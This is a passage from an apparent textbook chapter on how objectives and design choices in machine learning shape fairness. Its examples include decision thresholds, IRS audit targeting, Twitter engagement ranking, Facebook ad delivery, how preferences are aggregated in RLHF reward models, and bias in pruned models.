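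The original conflict disappears if the clinic records who needs an interpreter, because the model can then predict 10 minutes for one group and 20 for the other. The choice between average and worst-group loss therefore matters most when a model lacks the information or the flexibility to serve both groups well. Minimax training also protects only the groups that its designers define. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) similarly reports cases in which constraints meant to make decisions fairer left certain subgroups significantly worse off.

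### From the cost of errors to a threshold

When a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, somebody has to turn its probabilities into decisions. Let p be the probability that a person has the outcome, c_FP the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative. If the system acts, for example by sending a patient for tests, the expected cost is (1 − p)c_FP. If it doesn't act, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Acting is at least as good when

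(1 − p)c_FP ≤ p × c_FN,

which rearranges to

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. For ten patients who each have a 10% chance of being ill, testing all of them produces nine false alarms on average, and testing none misses one case on average, so the two choices are equally bad.

If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.5, which is also a common default in machine learning software. Suppose a calibrated model gives 900 patients a 2% chance of having a disease, 80 patients a 20% chance and 20 patients a 60% chance. About 46 of these 1,000 patients will have the disease. The table counts each false alarm as one unit of cost.

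| Threshold | False alarms | Missed cases | Total cost if the errors cost the same | Total cost if a missed case costs nine times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 34 | 42 | 314 |
| 0.1 | 72 | 18 | 90 | 234 |

A hospital that keeps the default decision threshold treats a missed illness as no worse than an unnecessary test, even though probably no one there believes that.

The invented lender's threshold of 0.2 implies that a default costs four times as much as turning away a good payer. For example, the lender might lose $1,200 on a typical default and $300 in profit on each good payer it refuses. These figures leave out what applicants lose. If a refused good payer has to spend an extra $900 to borrow elsewhere, and the lender counts that too, both errors cost $1,200 and the threshold rises to 0.5. The lender would then approve more applicants, and more borrowers would default,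 which could harm them too. The formula is easy to apply once someone has decided whose costs to include, a decision philosophers also discuss when they argue about values in science.

The rule needs calibrated probabilities. It also assumes that correct decisions have zero cost. If they don't, each error's cost should be the extra cost compared with the correct decision. The organisation must also be able to act on everyone above the threshold. A hospital program with a fixed number of places has to rank people and admit them from the top until it is full, so the number of places determines the threshold.

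### Applying costs during training or afterwards

A team that knows its error costs can train a model to give accurate probabilities and then adjust the decision threshold. Or it can weight the loss function so that missed cases count more during training. Weighting seems more thorough because it lets the costs influence what the model learns.

In *Misaligned by Design* (2025), the economists Autor, Caplin and colleagues tested this assumption on 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with a single disease or with no finding. Pneumonia made up only 0.3% of the training images. They trained one neural network with a loss function that weighted pneumonia 99 to 1 against every other class. They trained another without weights and applied the same weighting to its predictions after training.

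For each image, the weighted loss is −w_y log p_y, where y is the correct class, w_y is that class's weight, and p_y is the probability the model gives it. To apply the weights afterwards, one multiplies the unweighted probability of each class, q_y, by its weight and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_y = w_y q_y / Σ w_k q_k,

where the sum runs over all classes k.

Autor and colleagues ran each method five times and judged both by the weighted loss, which only the weighted network was trained to minimise. They did the same for three other lung and heart conditions. The last column of the table shows the change in a score for correct diagnoses, which uses the same weights.

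| Condition given extra weight | Loss with weighted training | Loss with weights applied afterwards | Reduction in loss | Gain in diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 6.96% | 5.82% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.22% | 2.25% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.49% | 0% |
| Infiltration (abnormal material in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.40% | 0% |

For pneumonia, applying the weights afterwards gave a lower loss in every run and at every stage of training. In two tests on everyday photographs with a different type of network, it reduced the loss by 27.3% and 15.4% but raised the score for correct classification by less than 1%.

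Autor and colleagues attribute the result to how weighting changes the amount a model can reduce its loss by learning to tell cases apart. In a simpler case with two classes, pneumonia and everything else, and 99-to-1 weights, the output that minimises the loss is 0.92 for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 0.99 for a patient with a 50% chance. Because these outputs are so close, learning to tell the two patients apart hardly reduces the loss, so training does little to move the model in that direction. Without weights, the best outputs are 0.1 and 0.5, and learning the difference reduces the loss much more.

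This explanation is incomplete because weighting makes some other distinctions more valuable. With costs of 99 to 1, patients with a 0.1% and a 1% chance of pneumonia should get weighted outputs of 0.09 and 0.5. Those costs imply a threshold of 1%, so the decision for these patients could go either way. Autor and colleagues accept that weighted training might work better where the early stages of learning are very easy. The case against weighted training therefore depends more on the experiments than on the theory.

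The experiments have several limits. The advantage appeared only when the researchers adjusted the unweighted network's predictions; otherwise, weighted training did better. In earlier work where the only task was to decide whether an X-ray showed pneumonia, three of the same economists found a much smaller difference. For the results in the table, the researchers used the test images to pick each run's best stopping point, which makes both methods look better than they are. Most of their tests used a single cost ratio, and none examined fairness between groups of patients.

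Still, the results make accurate probabilities a sensible starting point, and they are also more practical. Two hospitals that disagree about how serious it is to miss a case of pneumonia can share one model and set different thresholds, and a patient's representative can ask why either hospital chose its threshold. If those judgments are built into training, changing them means retraining the model.

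### Whether people underpay, or by how much

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can audit only a small share of tax returns, so it has to rank them. Since the 1970s it has used models that predict which returns are likely to be wrong. Conversable Economist's *The IRS Audit Algorithm and Racial Effects* (2023) compares an audit that has a 95% chance of changing a tax bill by less than $500 with one that has a 10% chance of changing it by more than $10,000. On average, the first is worth less than $475 and the second more than $1,000. An agency would choose the first to avoid fruitless audits but the second to raise revenue.

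Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, measured how this choice affects people with different incomes. They used about 71,900 tax returns from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had audited as a random sample, so the results weren't limited to people it already suspected. Some of their models predicted whether a return understated the tax due by more than $200, and others predicted the amount. Switching between the two changes the label as well as the loss function, but both labels come from the same audit records. The researchers then selected the 0.644% of returns that each model ranked highest, matching the average audit rate in those years.

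| Model | Prediction | Yearly revenue | Audits that found no substantial underpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear model, similar to the IRS's traditional method | Whether | $6.07 billion | 12.8% |
| Random forest, which combines many decision trees | Whether | $3.05 billion | 3.5% |
| Random forest | How much | $10.22 billion | 23.3% |

The random forest that predicted whether people had underpaid was nearly always right about the returns it ranked highest, but none of those returns came from the top fifth of incomes. When the same type of model predicted how much people had underpaid, audit rates rose almost steadily with income and revenue more than tripled. The random audits suggest that the results differed because richer people underpaid more often and by more, but less predictably, so ranking by likelihood selected poorer people whose errors were easier to spot.

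Predicting amounts also has a drawback, because nearly a quarter of the audits would fall on people who had reported their taxes more or less correctly. An agency that cares mainly about avoiding such audits could reasonably prefer the model that raises less money.

Black and colleagues also tried keeping the yes-or-no prediction and adding fairness constraints during training. Requiring equal audit rates across income groups reduced revenue from $3.05 billion to $2.75 billion. Requiring that underpayers at every income face the same chance of an audit reduced it to $0.69 billion, and adding the same requirement for compliant taxpayers reduced it to $0.53 billion. Even then, the audits didn't fully satisfy the constraints once the researchers limited the number of audits. When they left training unchanged and required only that audit rates never fall as income rises, revenue fell by $50 million.

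These figures are only a rough guide to the drop minimax training might cause, since the constraints aim for equality between groups, not the lowest loss in the worst-off one. The constrained models were also trained on resampled data, which may explain part of the drop. But predicting amounts brought audits closer to the real pattern of underpayment than any of the constraints did, and also raised revenue.

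This advantage depends on a large enough audit budget. Audits in the top tenth of incomes can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones. When Black and colleagues replaced the limit on the number of audits with a budget of $125 million, ranking by predicted amount raised $2.2 billion, while the random forest's ranking by likelihood raised $3.7 billion. Ranking by predicted amount per dollar of audit cost raised $21.1 billion, but nearly all the audits fell on people with lower incomes. Their audits are cheap partly because the IRS conducts many of them by post and treats a failure to reply as an admission.

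### Race and the kind of error that counts

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used about 148 million tax returns for 2014 to compare audit rates by race. The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low and moderate incomes.

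The choice between predicting the likelihood of underpayment and predicting its amount at first seemed to partly explain why the IRS audited black taxpayers at a higher rate. A working paper by Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) listed minimising fruitless audits among the policies that tend to raise black taxpayers' audit rate. Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023) reported that predicting the likelihood would lead to more audits of black taxpayers than of others, and that predicting the amount would lead to fewer.

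In their 2024 manuscript, Elzayn and colleagues found that predicting likelihood rather than amounts led to relatively more audits of black claimants when the aim was to find all unpaid tax, but relatively fewer when the aim was to find wrongly claimed credits. They concluded that the choice between likelihood and amounts didn't explain the actual gap, and that the kind of error the IRS looked for mattered more. The table shows their estimates for claimants of the credit, with about 1.45% audited in each case.

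| How the IRS selects claimants | Audit rate for black claimants | Audit rate for other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual audits of 2014 returns | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total underpayments | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual total underpayments | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The rows for actual errors show what an agency with perfect knowledge would do, so inaccurate predictions can't be the main reason for the reversal. Among the returns with the largest credit overclaims, 80% listed a dependent who didn't qualify. Black claimants made this mistake more often, possibly because they are less likely to be married and the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child. Among the returns with the largest total underpayments, 86% understated business income, and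 those who understated the most were disproportionately not black.

Inaccurate predictions seem to widen the gap. It was 1.08 percentage points when the researchers selected the largest actual overclaims and 1.75 when they selected the largest predicted ones. One possible cause is that the IRS uses birth certificates to check whether claimants are related to the children they list, and the father's details were missing for 53.6% of the children on black claimants' returns, compared with 36.9% for other claimants.

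The IRS had reasons to focus on credits. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*, the improper share of EITC payments rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022, although many of the errors were honest mistakes. Auditing a claimant without substantial business income also costs about $23, compared with $370 for a claimant with it. Elzayn and colleagues estimated that targeting total underpayment would raise the cost of auditing claimants nearly tenfold but uncover extra unpaid tax worth considerably more than the added cost.

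The IRS puts credit overclaims ahead of other errors, although Congress doesn't require it to. In the final journal article, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) attribute the gap among claimants largely to this policy choice. Someone could defend the policy by arguing that paying out a benefit wrongly is worse than failing to collect the same amount in tax, but better predictions wouldn't show whether that is true. Blank and Osofsky (2024) argue more generally that there is no clear technocratic answer to how the IRS should divide its enforcement effort, because the answer depends partly on how much priority vulnerable taxpayers deserve. They add that antidiscrimination law has no practical effect on these choices.

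The IRS acknowledged that it scrutinized black Americans more, according to a May 2023 New York Times headline quoted by Conversable Economist. The agency later said it would study whether it could check more business income by post, which could make audits of total underpayment cheaper. In *IRS Racial Audit Disparities Need Accountability to Be Resolved*, the columnist Leahey writes that the IRS has also committed to re-examining the causes of the racial gap in audits and refining its methods. Leahey thinks adjusting the algorithm isn't enough and wants the IRS to explain publicly what went wrong. Elzayn and colleagues' figures stop at returns for 2018, so they can't show whether these commitments have narrowed the gap.

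## Engagement and human preference as training objectives

A social media company never finds out how much a post was worth to the person who read it, so it usually trains its ranking models on what people do, such as clicking, replying and sharing. Chatbot developers have a similar problem, so they train their models on which of two answers people pick. In both cases, someone decides whose behaviour or opinions to record and how to combine them, so these objectives are not neutral, though they can seem so because they come from the public.

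### Turning clicks into a ranking

A feed algorithm typically predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in each of several ways. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where p₁ might be the chance of a like and w₁ the weight the company gives to likes. The posts with the highest scores appear first. In April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (2023).

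The table scores two invented posts with two invented sets of weights.

| Post | Like | Reply | Share | Score if every weight is 1 | Score if the weights are 1, 10 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| An insult aimed at a politician | 5% | 4% | 3% | 0.12 | 0.60 |

Both scores use the same predictions, which could be perfectly accurate, but the weights determine which post comes first. A company might weight replies heavily because conversations bring people back. But a reply can be a thank-you or an angry correction, and the formula counts both as evidence that the user wanted to see the post.

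Engagement ranking relies on revealed preferences (what people's behaviour suggests they want) rather than stated preferences (what they say they want). In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed, which is some evidence for this approach. The objection is that people may wish they had never seen an argument they can't stop reading.

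### An audit of Twitter's feed

To compare the two kinds of preference, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, reporting what emotions each tweet expressed, what emotions it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was and whether it was hostile to their opponents.

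The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one. Differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings varied within the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
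| Readers' feelings towards their opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The last two rows are the most direct test of whether engagement reveals what people value. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in date order. The chronological feed came from accounts they had chosen to follow, so that choice can't easily explain the difference, although the algorithm may have influenced whom they followed in the past.

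Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed. However, it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Breaking ties in favour of non-hostile tweets greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side. This version depends on the designers' view that hostility is bad, as well as on what users asked for.

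These results have limits. The re-ranking could choose from only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had already picked, so people might have accepted polite tweets from opponents if there had been more of them. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they reported their reactions straight after reading each tweet. A separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that changing the ranking for up to three months had no significant effect on hostility between political camps, but it couldn't test whether ranking encourages people to write angrier posts.

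Later researchers have looked for better ways to find out what users want. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a method that asks people about their personal values and uses the answers to re-rank their Twitter feeds. Participants compared the new feed with Twitter's own, side by side and without labels. Each feed showed the top twenty tweets from a pool of about 270, which was far larger than the pool Milli and colleagues had but still came entirely from Twitter's engagement feed. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults built news feeds for imagined people with particular values. The study recommends using stated preferences alongside engagement rather than in place of it. One practical reason to keep engagement is that few users fill in surveys or press "do not recommend", whereas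 everyone who opens the app produces clicks.

Some users state a preference by turning off the personalised feed. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Before the Dutch elections of October 2025, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in a Dutch court. The group complained that the option was hard to find and that the apps switched back to a profiled feed at the start of every session. According to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026), the court found that Meta had broken the act's rules on recommender systems.

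### Job ads that only some people see

Facebook also uses predicted engagement to decide who sees an advertisement. Whenever it has space for an ad, it holds an automatic auction. The formula, as Imana, Shen and colleagues give it in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), is

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality,

where the estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click.

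Suppose an employer bids $2 a click for a job ad, and the model predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. Ignoring ad quality, the ad is worth 6 cents when the user is a man and 4 cents when the user is a woman. If a rival ad is worth 5 cents for everybody, the job ad will reach every man and no women, not even the 2% who would have clicked on it. Real predictions differ from person to person, so the split is rarely this complete, but an auction can turn a small difference in predicted click rates into a large difference in who sees a job ad.

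Ali and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested this by running Facebook ads for eleven kinds of job at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and asking Facebook to aim for clicks. The audience for their lumberjack ads was over 90% male and over 70% white, while the audience for their janitor ads was over 65% female and over 75% black. They also ran housing ads, whose audience ranged from 51% to 72% black depending on the property. Facebook doesn't report the race of people who see an ad, so the researchers used voter records to target white people in some parts of North Carolina and black people in others, then inferred viewers' race from their location.

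Ali and colleagues tested whether the skew came from the algorithm following users' early clicks. They ran ads with stereotypically masculine or feminine pictures that were almost completely transparent, so people saw a white square. When the ads targeted all American adults, the invisible masculine pictures still reached a larger share of men than the invisible feminine ones, and each reached about the same share of men as its visible version. Users couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was probably classifying the images and predicting who would like them.

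Ads with smaller daily budgets reached proportionally more men, which fits an earlier suggestion that advertising to women costs more. Price differences could therefore skew an ad's audience even if Facebook made no predictions about who would find the ad relevant.

Ali and colleagues don't claim that every skew is wrong. Showing a cosmetics ad mostly to women may reinforce a stereotype but is unlikely to break the law. But American law forbids discrimination in ads for jobs, housing and credit. The researchers also caution that other advertisers' lumberjack ads might not produce the same results.

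Meta's defence is that it shows people the ads most relevant to them. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, answers with a 1950 Supreme Court ruling on segregated railway dining. The court held that a railway can't make up for refusing a passenger service by serving people like him on average. By the same reasoning, accurate predictions about women in general wouldn't justify hiding a job from a particular woman who wants it. Meta could reply that any system with limited space has to leave somebody out. That reply is stronger for shampoo ads than for job ads, because missing a shampoo ad does a person very little harm.

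### What Meta and the courts have changed

In its first response, which settled several lawsuits, Facebook stopped letting advertisers target housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or zip code. Ali and colleagues warned that this could make the delivery algorithm matter more, since it would have a larger audience to choose from.

A settlement with the American government in 2022 dealt with delivery itself. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, and built a "Variance Reduction System" for housing ads. The system compares each group's share of the times an ad appears, d, with its share of all the ads shown to the eligible audience, e. The variance is

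V = ½ Σ |e − d|,

summed over the groups. If men and women should each get 50% of an ad's appearances but men get 40%, V is ½(0.1 + 0.1), or 0.1. When the gap grows, the system changes the advertiser's bids to reach more of the group that is missing out.

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running the same ads with and without it 36 times. In the 18 comparisons by race, the variance was always above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. They had to estimate the target shares from the average delivery of ads that used the system, which probably makes it look more effective than it is. But the raw figures also changed. The audience for a hair product ad went from 60–65% black without the system to about 43% with it.

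On average, though, the system reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each thousand people by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair ad, both groups being compared saw it less. Imana and colleagues found that another method, which splits the advertiser's budget, reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so the loss seems to come from Meta's design and not from fairness itself.

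The settlement's measure is also flawed because it counts appearances instead of people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have a variance of zero. The target for race, at the 10% level, covers only 81% of ads with at least 1,000 appearances. If Meta exempted the largest 19%, about 79% of all appearances could fall outside the target, judging by the sizes of political ads. Imana and colleagues show that the settlement's terms allow this, but they don't show that Meta does it.

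Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair ad to be one of these, its audience was still 55–60% black, close to the result without the system. They tried only one ad this way, so the finding is tentative. The Justice Department said court oversight of the housing system would last until June 27, 2026.

Two European equality bodies have ruled against Meta over how its algorithm shows job ads. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm, which showed "typically female professions" mainly to women (Dotto, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). In October 2025, France's rights watchdog found indirect sex discrimination, but Meta rejected the ruling (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling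 against algorithm*, 2025).

American law is moving in more than one direction. In July 2025 a court in Washington, D.C., refused to dismiss a case alleging that Meta steers university ads by race. Brody, who formerly led the legal team behind the case, thinks state law can make up for weaker federal enforcement. In January 2026 the federal housing department (HUD, 2026) proposed a new rule on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral policy can be illegal if it harms one group without good reason.

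### Training chatbots on people's choices

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. This doesn't teach it which answers people find helpful or offensive, so developers often add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

| Step | What happens | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The model writes two or more answers to each prompt | Which prompts and answers to compare |
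| Rating | People choose the better answer | Who the raters are, and what "better" means |
| Reward model | A second model learns to predict the raters' choices | How to merge the choices of people who disagree |
| Optimisation | Training adjusts the language model to write answers with high rewards | How far to trust the reward model |

The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Developers commonly assume that the chance of a rater preferring the first of two answers is

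P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)],

which is known as the Bradley–Terry model. If the first answer scores one point more than the second, the predicted chance is 73%. Training looks for the scores that best fit the recorded choices.

The instructions raters receive have a large effect on the reward model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, used a public dataset in which raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then used prompts written to trick chatbots to test how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

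| Training data | Harmful answer preferred | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The harmlessness model was no better than chance at rating helpfulness. The combined model is a compromise between two instructions, but nobody explicitly decided how to trade helpfulness against harm. The trade-off came from merging the two sets of choices during training, which also merges disagreements between people in the same way.

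### How training merges disagreement

Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 45% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins and the scores that best fit these results with A's score set to 0.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 45% | | 100% | 0.725 | 0.53 |
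| C | 45% | 0% | | 0.225 | −0.99 |

A majority prefers A to both other answers, but B gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that 63% of raters would choose B over A, when only 45% do. A chatbot trained to maximise this reward would learn to give answer B.

This happens because one score per answer can't reproduce all three results, so training finds a compromise. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

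Σ P̂(a beats b) = Σ P(a beats b),

where both sums run over the other answers b, P is the observed share and P̂ the model's prediction. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins in total, so it must also have more actual wins. The scores therefore rank answers by their average win rate. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each candidate points according to its place on every ballot.

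Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds in general if raters compare every pair equally often and the reward model can give each answer any score. They also count each answer as tying with itself, which changes the averages to 0.65 for B and 0.53 for A but not the order.

The result depends on which answers the developers include. If they had never sampled C, A would have won by 55 to 45, even though every rater's preference between A and B would have been the same. Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% who like A best pretended to rank B last, B's average win rate would fall to 0.45 and C's would rise to 0.5, so A would win with 0.55.

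B might still be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last, while 45% of raters rank A last. A majority vote would select A, but choosing the answer with the most total benefit would require knowing how strongly raters feel, which their choices don't show.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from each mention of the grants and 20% gain twenty units. The average user gains 3.2 units, but raters vote 80 to 20 against the information, and the chatbot learns to leave it out. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. It can be recovered if disagreement acts like the same random noise for every answer, but that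 isn't the case here. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could let the people with the most extreme ones dominate.

Their partial remedy is to train a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where raters probably disagree. Ranking answers by the bottom of the range cut the preference for harmful answers from 25.1% to 13.4% in the best case, while agreement on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. This rule is sensible for dangerous requests, but applying it to every request would give people who dislike an answer something close to a veto, and the Pell Grant information might still rank lower.

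### Whose opinions reward models favour

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) tested whose opinions reward models favour by giving seven publicly available models multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Yang converted the models' scores for the possible answers into percentages and compared these with the answers of 60 social groups.

The models differed a good deal in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar across models. The average correlation between these rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical orders. It was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.05 for citizenship. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less well.

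Part of this pattern may come from the method. A reward model that gives all answers nearly equal scores will look similar to a group whose members are evenly divided, and different from one whose members mostly agree. That could make people with strong political views seem badly represented even if the model had no political leaning. The ranking of groups is therefore weaker evidence of favouritism than it appears.

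Yang's tests for stereotypes avoid this problem because they use only the highest-scoring answer. In one test, each model chose between a stereotype, its opposite and an irrelevant sentence. One of the seven models preferred the stereotype for every type of group, and another for racial groups. Most of the others showed no consistent preference. In a second test, all the models did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups.

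Yang tried three ways of telling the models which group to represent, such as adding a short biography to the prompt, but most models matched the groups better without them. The data come mostly from 2024 and from fairly small open models, so current commercial systems may behave differently. Yang also didn't train any chatbots on these rewards, so the study doesn't show how much of the bias would reach users.

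### Written principles and public input

Some developers replace human raters with a language model that compares answers using a written list of principles. The public can read and criticise such a list more easily than thousands of raters' private choices. But the model still has to interpret a principle such as "avoid stereotypes", and Yang's results are a reason to check how well it does so. The principles can also conflict. If developers include both helpfulness and harmlessness without ranking them, they leave open which takes priority, a question that was settled by default in the combined reward model.

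Developers could ask the public to write the principles or vote on them. This would give a say to more people than relying on a small pool of paid raters does, and it would make the method of counting votes explicit. The organisers would still have to choose whom to invite and how to count their votes. In the Pell Grant example, a representative sample in which most people were well off might reject the information as the raters did. Reserving seats for low-income students could help, but only if someone already knew that their interests were affected.

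A developer could also avoid merging preferences by training a separate reward model for each user or group. A low-income student would then be more likely to hear about the grants. Political questions are harder, because people may reward answers that agree with them. When Milli and colleagues gave Twitter users more of what they asked for, most of the tweets that disappeared came from the users' political opponents. A chatbot trained on one person's approval might similarly leave out opposing views.

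## Architectures, model size and compression

After choosing the records, label and loss function, a team still has to decide on the model's structure, size and training time. Some researchers doubt that these decisions contribute much to bias. In June 2020 PULSE, a program that sharpens blurred photographs of faces, turned a pixelated but recognisable picture of Barack Obama into the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same program trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied that the harms couldn't be reduced to the dataset.

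The two sides of this famous quarrel were closer than it suggested, judging by the tweets collected in the online magazine The Gradient. LeCun went on to list architecture and the objective function among the causes of social bias. But he maintained that data had become the main cause, because deep learning systems now learn their own features from raw inputs instead of relying on features that engineers design by hand. He wrote that choosing one standard type of network over another wouldn't in itself bias a system towards certain kinds of people. Maxim Raginsky, another researcher, called this a bold assertion that needed proof. The artist Mario Klingemann got more non-white faces from the same pixelated picture and image generator by changing only the random starting points of the search.

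LeCun's preferred fix was to show the model every category equally often during training. Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, objects that this requires knowing which traits matter and having labels for them, which is rarely feasible for huge collections of images or text. She also points out that engineers already accept that architecture and training settings affect a model's accuracy, so they should expect these choices to affect whom the errors affect. She compares training to building a house from a fixed stock of bricks, where a bigger living room leaves fewer bricks for the other rooms.

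Hooker doesn't deny that data matter. In most of the experiments described below, the disadvantaged group is rare in the training data, and the model's design determines how much that rarity reduces performance on the group.

### What a small or rigid model leaves out

Suppose a school orders shirts in only two sizes. Forty-five pupils measure 60 centimetres around the chest, 45 measure 70 and ten measure 80. The two sizes that minimise the average squared misfit are 60 and 71.8 centimetres. These fit the first 90 pupils well, but the ten largest get shirts that are 8.2 centimetres too tight. If the school made one size for those ten, the other 90 would have to share a 65-centimetre shirt, and the total squared misfit would nearly triple. With three sizes, the school could fit every pupil exactly.

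The measurements are complete and accurate, so how badly the ten pupils fare depends on how many sizes the school will pay for. K-means, a basic algorithm for sorting data into groups, performs the same calculation. Stinson describes a similar case in which k-means puts both of its centres inside the larger of two groups and in effect treats the smaller group as outliers. A neural network with few adjustable numbers is limited in a similar way, though nobody can inspect its "sizes" directly.

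A model's structure can also rule out some answers. In 2020 the British government cancelled school-leaving exams because of COVID-19 and used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had given. According to Stinson, the model couldn't predict an A*, the top grade, for a pupil whose school had never had one, however good the pupil's record was. Grades fell on average at state schools in poor neighbourhoods and rose at fee-paying schools. The algorithm used every school's past results, so missing data weren't the cause. LeCun could fairly reply that this was a hand-designed model, the kind he had said was prone to bias.

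Hooker cites research showing that neural networks learn rare and difficult patterns late in training. A team that stops training early to save money may therefore end up with a model that has learned the common cases but not the rare or difficult ones.

### Pruning and quantisation

Companies often shrink a model so that it runs on a phone or costs less to operate. Pruning removes most of the network's connections, usually the weakest ones. Quantisation stores the network's numbers less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 32.

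*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) tested both on a network that judged whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men 0.85%. Removing 95% of the connections lowered overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. The table shows error rates before and after pruning, with the latter calculated from the relative changes reported in the paper.

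| Group, as labelled in the dataset | False positives, full model | False positives, pruned | False negatives, full model | False negatives, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.9% | 1.4% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Women | 4.1% | 4.4% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| Young | 2.6% | 2.7% | 21.4% | 28.6% |
| Not young | 3.2% | 4.3% | 24.5% | 33.1% |

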